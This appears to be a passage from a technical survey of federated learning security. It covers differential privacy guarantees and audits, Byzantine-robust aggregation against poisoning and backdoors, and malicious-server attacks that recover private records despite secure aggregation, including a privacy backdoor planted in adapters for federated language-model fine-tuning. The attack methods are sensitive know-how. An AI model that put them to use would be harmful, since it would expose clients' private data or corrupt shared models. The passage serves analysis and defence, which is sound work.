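| Server sees each update | no protection | protected | depends on the masking |
| Server sees aggregate | no protection | protected | protected |
| Client sees aggregate | protected | protected | protected |
| Client chooses its data | limits a few attackers | limits a few attackers | limits a few attackers |
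| Client alters its update or weight | limits a few attackers | no protection | no protection without a check on clipping |

Enthoven and Al-Ars gave differential privacy a single row of ratings, which cannot be accurate for all three variants. "Protected" here means protected to the extent that ε is small.

Local noise also makes it easier for dishonest clients to distort the result. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains this with a yes-or-no question. Suppose 1,000 clients hold +1 or −1, and each reports its true value with probability 55% and the opposite otherwise. The average report is then only a tenth of the true average, so the server multiplies it by ten. If ten attackers change their reports from −1 to +1, they move the result by 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.2. If they instead lied about their data but followed the protocol, they would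 move it by only 0.02 on average.

Cheu and colleagues proved that every single-message protocol of this kind has the same weakness. For averages of gradients, the attackers' influence grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so stronger privacy increases it. Cheu and colleagues recommend cryptographic methods that imitate central noise, such as multiparty computation.

Hospitals can avoid much of the accuracy loss from local noise by protecting individual records instead of whole clients. During its own training, each hospital clips every record's gradient and adds noise once per batch, so many records share the noise that protects patients from the server. Xie and colleagues proved that the shared model then has the same guarantee as the hospital with the largest ε, because each record belongs to only one hospital.

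### Membership inference and reconstruction

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let E be the set of results that would lead an attacker to say "this client took part". The inequality then becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

With ε = 0.5, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of absent clients can correctly identify at most 1.65% of present ones. An attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a client took part can guess correctly at most 62% of the time with ε = 0.5, 73% with ε = 1 and 99.97% with ε = 8, ignoring δ.

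Reconstruction is harder for the attacker, so a larger ε can still be useful against it. Suppose a client's secret is one of N equally likely values. If training leaves out that client's data, an attacker guesses the right value with probability 1/N, so if training includes it, the probability is at most e^ε/N + δ. At ε = 8, this bound is about 30% for a four-digit PIN and 0.3% for a secret with a million possible values.

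*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) tested this with record-level noise. The attacker knew every training image but one and saw every noisy gradient. The attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs. An attack that used only the final model failed at every reasonable setting.

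An attacker with a short list of candidate images is more dangerous. For that case, Hayes and colleagues proved a limit on any attack's success and found an attack that came close to it. They also showed that different training settings with the same ε and δ can allow quite different rates of reconstruction. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes how leakage in general can also differ at the same ε and δ when batch size, learning rate and number of steps vary.

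### What the guarantee does not hide

Differential privacy does not hide facts true of a whole group. Suppose several hospitals train a model that links a drug to kidney damage. Anyone who knows that Anna takes the drug can now infer that her kidneys are at risk. This does not violate the guarantee, because the hospitals would have found the same link without Anna's record.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) builds this distinction into its measure of reconstruction. It divides the attacker's error by the error of the best guess based only on knowledge of the population. A ratio of one means that training revealed nothing useful beyond what that knowledge provides, even if it makes the record easy to guess.

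Record-level protection also leaves a client's overall profile exposed. If a hospital treats mostly cancer patients, removing one of its 10,000 patients hardly changes that proportion, so the noise need not hide it. A password that a phone user typed 20 times is also exposed, because the full guarantee covers only one of the 20 examples.

### Groups of clients and the limit on poisoning

The guarantee weakens quickly for several records or clients together. Remove k clients one at a time, and let Pⱼ be the probability of some result after j removals. Applying the definition twice gives

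P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · P₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · P₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

and after k steps

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) · Pₖ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For a group of size k, ε becomes kε, and δ grows faster. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, a group of ten has an ε of 5 and a δ of about 0.0023.

The same inequality limits poisoning, because k attackers cannot make a bad result much more likely than it would be without them. Suppose training without the attackers produces a model with a certain backdoor 1% of the time, and ε = 0.5 for the whole training run:

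| Attackers | Highest possible chance of the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 10 | no limit |

This limit holds for any attack strategy, but ten attackers are few among a million phones. Many deployed systems also have a larger ε, which weakens the limit further.

Xie and colleagues derived a similar condition for a single prediction. Let A be the model's average confidence in its top class when all clients are honest, and B its confidence in the runner-up, both averaged over the randomness in training. The top class stays the same as long as the number of attackers is below

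K = (1 / 2ε) · ln( (A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (B(e^ε − 1) + δ) )

If A = 0.9, B = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, K is 2.9, so the prediction provably withstands two attackers. A smaller ε doesn't always raise K, because more noise makes the model less confident and brings A and B closer together. Xie and colleagues also found that more heterogeneous data lowered the number of attackers the model could tolerate, because it made the model less accurate.

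These results assume that a trusted server clips the updates and adds the noise. If clients clip their own updates before masking them, a malicious client can skip the clipping. A trusted server can also cap each client's weight. McMahan and colleagues let weight grow with the number of examples only up to a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 100, the client in the earlier example that falsely claims 9,100 examples still gets a weight of 10% instead of 91%. Clipping and noise may stop more attackers in practice than the proofs guarantee, and later experiments on backdoors test this.

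### Auditing the guarantee

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, provided that the code matches the algorithm in the proof. An audit gives a lower limit by attacking the system. The auditor plants an unusual record or client, called a canary, in some training runs and leaves it out of others. They then measure how often an attack detects it. Rearranging the definition gives

ε ≥ ln( (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate )

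An attack that detects 40% of planted canaries with 5% false alarms implies an ε of at least ln(8) ≈ 2.1, so an operator's claim of ε = 1 would be wrong. A real audit must also allow for sampling error, which is why many methods need hundreds or thousands of training runs.

For federated learning, where even one run can take weeks, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, put 1,000 canary clients into a single run. Each canary sends a random update. In a model with millions of parameters, random updates are almost perpendicular to one another and to the real ones, so the auditor can test for each canary separately. They trained a word-prediction model on posts by 341,000 Stack Overflow users, each of whom took part in one round:

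| Proved ε | Estimate if the attacker sees every round | Estimate if the attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|
| none (clipping only) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The estimate of 382 exceeds the proved maximum of 300, so these figures are approximate, and Andrew and colleagues stress that they are not formal bounds. The two estimates still differ strikingly, but the lower figures apply only if something hides the intermediate models, such as trusted hardware on the clients' devices. In ordinary federated learning, the server and a group of colluding clients can see many of those models. The estimates also rose sharply when each canary took part several times.

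Recent audits of record-level training measured privacy loss close to the proved limit when the attacker sees every step. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, also used a single run with many canaries. On CIFAR-10, with a proved ε of 8, they measured at least 6.7, whereas two earlier one-run methods had found 4.7 and 3.3. The training was the same, so the earlier figures were lower because those audits were weaker. The new calculation assumes that the canaries' scores follow a Gaussian distribution, which the paper justifies mathematically for this type of training.

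In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) measured a lower ε with access to only the final model. They tried three kinds of specially built canary against models with a proved ε of 10, and the highest measured values were 3.5 for digits and 2.9 for CIFAR-10. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) attributes such gaps partly to attackers who cannot see the gradients and partly to loose proofs and audits.

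Modi and colleagues also removed the most unusual records during training, without changing the proved ε of 10. The measured ε for the same canaries fell to between 0 and 0.7. This drop may not mean much for ordinary records, since the filter removes the kind of record that auditors plant. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the true leakage is lower or existing audits miss some of it.

Audits can also expose mistakes in how people apply a proof. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that four implementations, three of which used Meta's Opacus library, leaked more than the claimed guarantee allowed. The guarantee applied to the noisy sum, but the implementations divided that sum by a number that depended on the data.

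The division matters because it changes the size of the noise. In the example with noise of 9.7, dividing by 1,001 clients instead of 1,000 makes the noise 0.1% smaller in every entry. An attacker who knows the other updates can subtract them and, across a million entries, measure the size of the noise to within about 0.07%. That gives a hint of whether the last client took part. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that leakage grew with the number of entries, though they audited only small datasets, where one record changes the divisor most. A system can avoid the problem by dividing by a number fixed in advance.

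### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy depends heavily on the task. Modi and colleagues trained these models from scratch with record-level noise:

| Proved ε | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 71.4% |

The best models trained without differential privacy exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Modi and colleagues cite earlier work that passed 80% with an ε of about 8, but an ε that large provides almost no guarantee against membership inference.

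An operator with enough clients can limit the loss of accuracy by using more computation. McMahan and colleagues' language model predicted the next word correctly 17.6% of the time without noise and 17.5% with a client-level ε of 4.6. They raised the number of clients per round from 100 to 5,000, which took about 60 times as much computation in total. A federation of ten hospitals has too few clients to do this. If it protected each hospital as a whole with the noise from the first example, every entry of the average would have noise of 0.97, almost as much as the maximum length of an entire update.

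## What the theorems on robust aggregation prove

Differential privacy limits poisoning only if there are few attackers and ε is small. Robust aggregation, which uses rules such as the median, is designed specifically to defend against poisoning. Its theorems bound how far a minority of clients can move the result, even if those clients, called Byzantine clients, send arbitrary updates, know everyone else's updates and coordinate their attacks.

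Averaging fails against even one such client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule of the form λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where Vᵢ is client i's update and the λs are fixed weights other than zero. An attacker who controls client n and wants the result to be U sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Suppose four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for some parameter, and the server takes a plain average of these and one attacker's update. If the attacker knows the honest updates, they can make the average −3 by sending 5 · (−3) − 4 = −19. Without knowing them, the attacker can't hit −3 exactly but can still push the average as far as they like.

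### Five rules and how many attackers they tolerate

Let n be the number of clients in a round and f the number of Byzantine ones. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that aggregate each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values. The trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, where k must be at least f.

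The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all n points. Minimising the total squared distance would give the ordinary average. Because the geometric median doesn't square the distances, a distant update pulls it no harder than a near one.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's update and discards all the others. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. Counting only near neighbours prevents an attack by two colluding clients. If the rule counted all distances, one attacker could send 50 to pull the centre away from the four honest values above, and the other could send 10.8, which would then lie exactly at the centre and be selected.

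Bulyan, introduced in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), combines both approaches. It applies Krum or a similar rule repeatedly to select n − 2f updates. It then averages, for each parameter, the n − 4f selected values closest to the median.

| Rule | Condition | Most Byzantine clients among 100 | Clients needed to tolerate one |
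|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | – | 0 | – |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f < n | 49 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 2f < n | 49 | 3 |
| Geometric median | 2f < n | 49 | 3 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 48 | 5 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 24 | 7 |

No aggregation rule that relies only on the updates can tolerate half of the clients being malicious. If 50 clients send one value and 50 send another, the server cannot determine from the updates which group is honest.

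The condition has to hold in every round, which is harder to ensure when the server selects phones at random. If 20% of all phones are malicious and the server picks 50, it gets 10 malicious ones on average, but 12 or more in about 29% of rounds. Bulyan tolerates only 11. A sybil attack with enough fake phones can also exceed any of these limits.

### Five clients, three kinds of fifth update

Here the first four clients are honest and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The rules allow for one Byzantine client, so the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values.

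| Fifth update | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Average of honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, from an attacker | 10.8 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1, from an attacker | 1.02 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5, from an honest client with rare data | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

For single numbers the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. Bulyan can't run because it needs seven clients.

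All the robust rules ignore the 50. The false 1.1 is harder to handle. Krum gives 1.0 and 1.1 the same score, so the result depends on how it breaks ties. The median happens to match the honest average, but the server can't tell, because any of the values it receives (0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1) could be false. The honest average is 1.0 if one of the 1.1s is false and 1.05 if the 0.9 is false, so the median is off by 0.05 in the second case. A rule that returned 1.025 would be off by 0.025 in both cases, and no rule can do better in both.

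In the last row, the robust rules do worse than the plain average. The fifth client is honest, but its update looks like an attack, so the rules exclude it and miss the honest average by about 0.8. If this happens in every round, the shared model learns almost nothing from that client's data. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warn in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such rules, that robust methods can mistakenly discard honest updates as outliers when clients' data differ a lot. This might happen to a children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals.

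### How close together honest updates must be

Robust aggregation can fail even when most clients are honest. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two false ones of −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1 but the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The attack succeeds because the honest updates vary too much relative to their average.

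Blanchard and colleagues' theorem on Krum excludes such cases. It assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient g. If s is the typical distance of an honest update from g, the theorem requires

η · s < ‖g‖, where η = √( 2 · ( n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

If honest updates differ from the true gradient by at most 1/η of its length, Krum's result points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from that gradient, so training makes progress. With five clients and one attacker, η is 4.2 and the limit is 24%. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, η is 36 and the limit is 2.8%.

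Clients can cut the spread to a tenth by computing each gradient on 100 times as many examples. But the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches its optimum, so any remaining spread eventually violates the condition.

Yin and colleagues asked how accurate the final model can be if all clients' data come from the same distribution. Let each client hold N examples, and let α = f/n be the Byzantine share. For problems whose error surface is a bowl with a single lowest point, they showed that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

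(1/√N) · (α + 1/√n)

The factor 1/√N is the noise from each client's limited data. Without attackers, averaging over n clients would multiply this noise by 1/√n, and attackers add α to that multiplier. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, α and 1/√n are both 0.1, so the attackers roughly double the error. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median if each client holds at least about as many examples as there are clients.

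Quadrupling the data per client halves the error, including the part due to the attackers. This result depends on all clients having similar data.

### The limit when honest clients' data differ

If clients' data differ systematically, collecting more data from each client doesn't remove the difference. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule by a number κ such that

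(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates)

for every possible set of n − f honest clients. They proved that κ cannot be smaller than f / (n − 2f). For five clients and one attacker, this minimum is 1/3, which a small example explains. Suppose four clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is false, the honest updates agree perfectly, their variance is zero, and the rule must return exactly 0. But if one of the zeros is false, the honest updates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance.

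With ten attackers among 100 clients, the minimum is 0.125. Allouah and colleagues' limits, ignoring constant factors, are 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum and 1.3 for both kinds of median. For Krum and the medians, the limit stays at about 1 even without attackers, because the middle of a lopsided set of honest values differs from their average.

The remedy they propose, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, before the rule is applied. In the five-client example with the false 50, each honest update becomes 1.0 and the false one becomes 13.3. The trimmed mean is then exactly 1.0 instead of 1.03. Mixing reduces κ to at most

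8f / (n − f) · (κ + 1)

The leading factor is 0.08 with one attacker among 100 clients but 0.89 with ten, so the proved benefit is substantial only when attackers are rare. The benefit was larger in tests. On handwritten digits, with 4 of 17 clients Byzantine and data that differed greatly between clients, mixing raised Krum's worst accuracy across five attacks from 10% to 70%.

Mixing doesn't help a lone client with rare data. The client's honest update of 5 becomes 2.0, the others become 1.0, and both the median and the trimmed mean still return 1.0. Bucketing, an older alternative, groups the updates at random and averages each group before aggregation. Allouah and colleagues object that its guarantee holds only on average over the random groupings.

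Even the best rule faces a limit that depends on the data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe how much honest clients differ by two numbers, G and B:

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

Here gᵢ is an honest client's gradient and ḡ is the honest average. G covers the disagreement that remains at the optimum, where ḡ is zero. B covers the extra disagreement further away. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee any accuracy unless

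f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and that below this share the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the final model can still be as large as

(1/4) · G² · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f)

A length of zero would mean that training had reached the honest clients' optimum. For 100 clients, in units of G²:

| Byzantine clients | Unavoidable error if B² = 0 | Unavoidable error if B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
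| 10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 0.13 | no limit |

The proof uses the same ambiguity as the false 1.1. It constructs two groups of clients that have different optimal models, and either group could be the honest one. Any model the server chooses is therefore wrong for at least one group. Once the Byzantine share reaches 1/(2 + B²), the two optima can be arbitrarily far apart.

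In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and the attackers reversed the sign of their updates. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, all with mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. A quarter is the theoretical limit for B² = 2, but Allouah and colleagues could only estimate B for this task. The test therefore supports the claim that the limit can be far below one half, but it doesn't confirm the exact formula. An operator would also have to estimate B, because it depends on the honest clients' gradients and the operator doesn't know which clients are honest.

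### Why small shifts add up in large models

Suppose each update has a million entries and honest values vary independently in each entry, with a standard deviation of 1. A tenth of the clients are Byzantine and send a value one standard deviation above the honest average in every entry. None of these values looks suspicious, since about one in six honest values is higher. The Byzantine values shift the median by about 0.14 in each entry, so the shift across all entries has a length of about 0.14 × √1,000,000 = 140. This length grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters.

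According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the best achievable error is on the order of √α times the standard deviation in the direction where honest updates vary most. That is about 0.3 here.

κ does not depend on d because it compares the error with the total variance of honest updates, which itself grows with d. A typical honest update in the example is 1,000 away from the average, so a shift of 140 seems modest. But the honest deviations point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out when averaged, whereas the attackers' shifts all point the same way.

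Rules that measure distances between whole vectors have a related weakness, in that they can miss a large change to a single entry. An attacker can shift one entry by 1,000, and the update can still be no further from the others, by Krum's distance measure, than an honest one. Bulyan's second step removes such a value because it checks each entry separately, but it is less suited to catching small shifts spread over all the entries.

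*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) calls an aggregation rule weak if its error limit grows with √d, and strong if the limit does not depend on d. It classifies both medians and the trimmed mean as weak.

Filtering is a common strong method in which the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most. In the example, this is the direction in which all entries rise together. Honest updates vary by about 1 along it, while the attackers' updates stand out by 1,000. The server removes each update with a probability proportional to how far it stands out, and repeats the search until no direction shows unusual variation.

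Finding that direction exactly requires a table of how every parameter varies with every other. For a million parameters, the table has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier strong methods take at least n · d² operations. The median takes about n · d operations, and Krum takes about n² · d.

Lee and colleagues' method, RandEigen, takes roughly n · d operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. It first compresses every update with a random projection that approximately preserves distances, then looks for the direction in this smaller space. On image classifiers with about 262,000 parameters, it took about 2.5 seconds per round, while two earlier methods took about 37 seconds. Those methods had to process the parameters in blocks of 1,000, so their theoretical guarantee no longer applied.

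RandEigen's proof covers a Byzantine share of up to 1/12. It limits the expected error to

√20 · (2/α + 2)

times the standard deviation of honest updates in the worst direction. At α = 1/12 this factor is 116, which is large, although it stays the same for a model with a billion parameters. Oddly, the factor rises to about 900 when only 1% of clients are Byzantine. This must be a weakness of the proof, since fewer attackers can't do more harm.

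The proof also assumes that removing up to 5α of the honest updates (42% at the maximum share) would hardly change their average. Clients with rare data are a problem for strong aggregators too. Lee and colleagues add that an attack might achieve its goal without biasing any single step much, and a limit on the bias per step would not stop such an attack.

### A server with data of its own

A server that holds some trustworthy data doesn't need an honest majority. In Cao, Fang and colleagues' *FLTrust* (2020), the operator collects a small clean dataset, and the server computes its own update from it in every round. The server then gives each client's update the weight

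max(0, cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that update and its own. An update at 60 degrees gets a weight of 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more gets none. Before averaging, the server also scales every update to the length of its own. If its own update is 1.0 in the five-client example, the false 50 shrinks to 1.0, and a false −50 would count for nothing.

With fewer than 100 clean examples on the server, a model for handwritten digits had an error rate of 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious and knew the defence. Ordinary averaging had the same error rate without an attack. However, the server's data must resemble the clients' data. An honest client has no influence if its update is at right angles to the server's, which is more likely when the client's data is rare. The operator also needs permission to hold such data, which may be easy to get for typed text but hard for medical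 records.

### No privacy from the server or from other clients

Robust aggregation gives no privacy. The server normally needs every update in readable form to sort their values or measure the distances between them, so a curious server can apply gradient inversion to each one. González and colleagues therefore describe a trusted central server.

Enthoven and Al-Ars were therefore right to give these rules a minus wherever the server or a client tries to read private data. Krum can expose a client more than averaging does. The server applies one client's update to the shared model without mixing it with others, so any client that receives the models before and after the round can subtract one from the other. A client that knows the server's learning rate can then recover the update exactly. Without the learning rate, the client can still use the division attack on a linear layer.

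## Experiments on reading data from the aggregate

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but the server still receives their sum, and every client receives the resulting model. How much an attacker can read from the sum depends largely on whether the server follows the protocol. A curious server gets little from gradient matching, because a sum over many clients is the gradient of one very large batch. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) cites a leading matching attack that recovered only 28% of the images in a batch of 48, whereas a round with 100 clients and 64 images each is a batch of 6,400. A malicious server has an easier task because it can send clients weights chosen to keep their records separate in the sum.

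### How altered weights separate records

Fowl and colleagues put an extra fully connected layer at the front of the model. As in Gong and colleagues' attack, its neurons have identical weights and staggered biases, so each neuron activates only for images whose average brightness, for example, exceeds its threshold. The weights leading out of the layer are also the same for every neuron, so an image has the same δ in every neuron it activates.

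Suppose three clients each train on one image of two pixels: (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4). Their brightness is 1, 3 and 5, and their δ is 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The server sees only the sums:

| Neuron's threshold | Images that activate it | Summed weight gradient | Summed bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all three | (7, 3) | 2 |
| 2 | (4, 2) and (6, 4) | (5, 3) | 1 |
| 4 | (6, 4) | (3, 2) | 0.5 |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves (2, 0) and 1, and dividing (2, 0) by 1 gives the first image, (2, 0). Subtracting the third row from the second leaves (2, 1) and 0.5, which gives the second image, (4, 2). The third row alone gives the third image, (6, 4). The server therefore recovers all three images even though the masking protocol works exactly as proven.

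Two images whose brightness falls between the same two thresholds stay blended. To space the thresholds well, the server needs a rough estimate of how brightness varies among the clients' images, which it can get from a small sample of similar pictures. With 128 neurons in front of a ResNet-18, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, with an average reconstruction quality of 75.75 decibels. An attacker who wants only one picture needs two neurons, which add about 1% to the model's parameters. Using this version, they extracted a single photograph of a minibus from the sum over 16,384 images. They estimate that it succeeds on about one batch in four, regardless of batch size.

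When a client takes several local steps, the thresholds shift and the subtraction no longer works. Fowl and colleagues therefore built a variant in which each neuron responds only to a narrow band of brightness, so no subtraction is needed. It recovered about 70% of 64 images that a client had spread over eight steps.

The attack doesn't reveal which client sent a picture, unless the picture itself identifies the client, as a licence plate might. The attack also depends on the extra layer, and it did far worse in Gong and colleagues' test, where it was not allowed to add one. Models for text and tables often already have a suitable layer.

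Adding noise might prevent this, because an error in the bias gradient makes the division inaccurate. However, Fowl and colleagues could still see private images after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry.

### Singling out a client

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how a malicious server can isolate the update of any client it chooses. The server sends the genuine model to its target and a sabotaged copy, whose neurons never activate, to everyone else. These neurons have zero gradients, so the other clients return zeros. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 would normally send 4, 7 and 9. If the server targets client 3, the first two send 0 and the sum is 9. The attack works with any number of clients, and the server can run gradient inversion on the result as if there were no secure aggregation.

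Even a perfect aggregation protocol wouldn't prevent this, because the server influences the clients' inputs through the models it sends.

A stealthier version alters the gradients of only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions. The server prepares the target's copy of the model so that these gradients are nonzero only if the batch contains what the server is looking for, such as a particular record. The other clients' copies always give zero for these gradients, so a single entry of the sum can reveal whether the target holds the record.

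*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma et al., 2023) extended the idea to all clients at once. The server places convolutional filters before the altered layer and gives each client different ones, so each client's images affect a separate block of weights. The blocks stay separate in the sum, and staggered thresholds separate the images within each block. With 100 clients holding 64 CIFAR-100 images each, the server recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images (83%) from one round of federated averaging and could tell which client each came from. Across three datasets the rate was 76% to 86%, while earlier attacks recovered less than 1% under the same conditions. The model has to grow with the number of clients, since each needs its own filters.

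Both attacks require the server to send different models to different clients. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that clients check that they all received the same model. Flamingo does this with a hash of the model, but the check can't detect a tampered model sent to every client, such as one with Fowl and colleagues' extra layer. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) adds that such checks are useless in personalised and asynchronous federated learning, which deliberately give clients different models.

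Clients could instead demand a cryptographic proof that each new model was computed correctly from the last round's updates. These proofs take a lot of computation and don't cover weights that the server planted before the first round.

### Moving the thresholds between rounds

Fowl and colleagues' attack requires prior information about the data. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) replaces this information with a search over several rounds. The server starts with evenly spaced thresholds. If two neighbouring neurons return the same result, no record lies between their thresholds, and the server discards that interval. In the next round it places new thresholds inside the remaining intervals, and it continues until each contains a single record. It also sets the last layer so that each record has nearly the same δ in every round. The number of rounds grows only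 logarithmically with the batch size.

They tested the attack on smartphone motion data, with 4,096 records in the batch and 1,000 neurons in the layer. The older attack in the comparison sets the weights at random and hopes that a neuron responds to one record alone:

| Rounds | Records recovered by the search | Records recovered by the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.33% |
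| 10 | 71% | 0.62% |
| 30 | 99% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 2.2% |

A single neuron can separate a record from all the others only if the record lies at the edge of the data. Diana and colleagues proved that, for several common distributions, the share of such records shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. Their own attack avoids this limit by comparing neighbouring neurons.

In these tests the server saw one client's gradients. Diana and colleagues argue that the search would also work on a securely aggregated sum, though the server might not learn whose records it had found. The search on a sum would require the same clients to return gradients on the same data for dozens of rounds, each taking a single step on all of its data. A few hospitals might do this, but phones that take part once would not. The only robust defence Diana and colleagues know of is for each client to add noise itself.

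### Leaks planted in language-model adapters

Organisations that fine-tune a language model together often freeze the model and train only an adapter, a small network attached to it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, planted a leak in such an adapter. The adapter contains a layer of 2,000 neurons, each of which responds only to a narrow range of a random measurement of the text. Most training texts therefore activate a neuron of their own, and do so only once. The server divides that neuron's change in weights by its change in bias to get the numbers that represent the text inside the model, then converts them back into words.

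Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, blend each gradient with earlier ones, but the attack also works with them because each neuron changes at most once. The adapter doesn't affect the model's answers because it adds the same amount to every number that represents a word, and the next step, layer normalisation, subtracts their average.

In the main tests, ten clients held 800 texts each and took 16 local steps, and secure aggregation hid their updates. The server targeted one client and gave the others biases that almost no text could activate. It recovered between 53% and 80% of the target's texts, depending on the model, dataset and optimiser (the paper's abstract gives 59% to 79%). This is close to the 67% of texts that would each have a range to themselves if 800 texts fell at random into 2,000 ranges. The rate was stable from 5 to 25 clients, as expected when all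 but one send almost nothing.

With plain gradient steps, the recovered texts were nearly verbatim. With AdamW, they were less accurate, and a passage about a singer's break from performing included the phrase "several hiatus beside hers music career". The server sets the ranges using its own sample texts. When those texts came from a different dataset, the rate varied from 25% to 74%.

### Whether clients can detect tampering

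*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that attacks by a malicious server cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect in realistic systems. It considers extra layers the easiest case, because if a client loads the server's weights into its own copy of the model, the software either reports an error or ignores the extra layer. This assumes that the client has its own copy of the model's design. Fowl and colleagues had in mind services that let outside companies train their own models on users' devices. A server that distributes adapters may also supply the design.

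Altered weights can also leave traces, such as filters that pass an image through unchanged or rows that are all identical. An existing test compares the largest gradient in a batch with the sum of the others and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds 1. Wang and Li found that the ratio stayed near 0 for Fowl and colleagues' layer, which exposes many images at once without any one dominating. They could see the identical rows when they plotted the weights. But Fowl and colleagues note that a server could shuffle the neurons, mix in random rows, and leave the layer inactive until the round in which it attacks.

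SEER, an attack by Garov and colleagues, is harder to detect because its weights are trained together with a secret decoder on the server and contain no obvious pattern. It can extract one image from a batch of 512. A server that selects images by a fixed range of brightness can isolate exactly one image from a large batch at most about 37% of the time. SEER succeeds more than 90% of the time by targeting, for example, the darkest image in the batch.

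SEER relies on batch normalisation, which makes the processing of one image depend on the others in the batch. Wang and Li observe that many newer models use other kinds of normalisation, and that several local steps overwrite SEER's carefully trained weights. But these conditions don't stop every attack. Shi and colleagues' adapter uses layer normalisation to hide and still works after 16 local steps. Clients could detect it if they looked for its identical rows and unusual biases, which is consistent with Wang and Li's argument.

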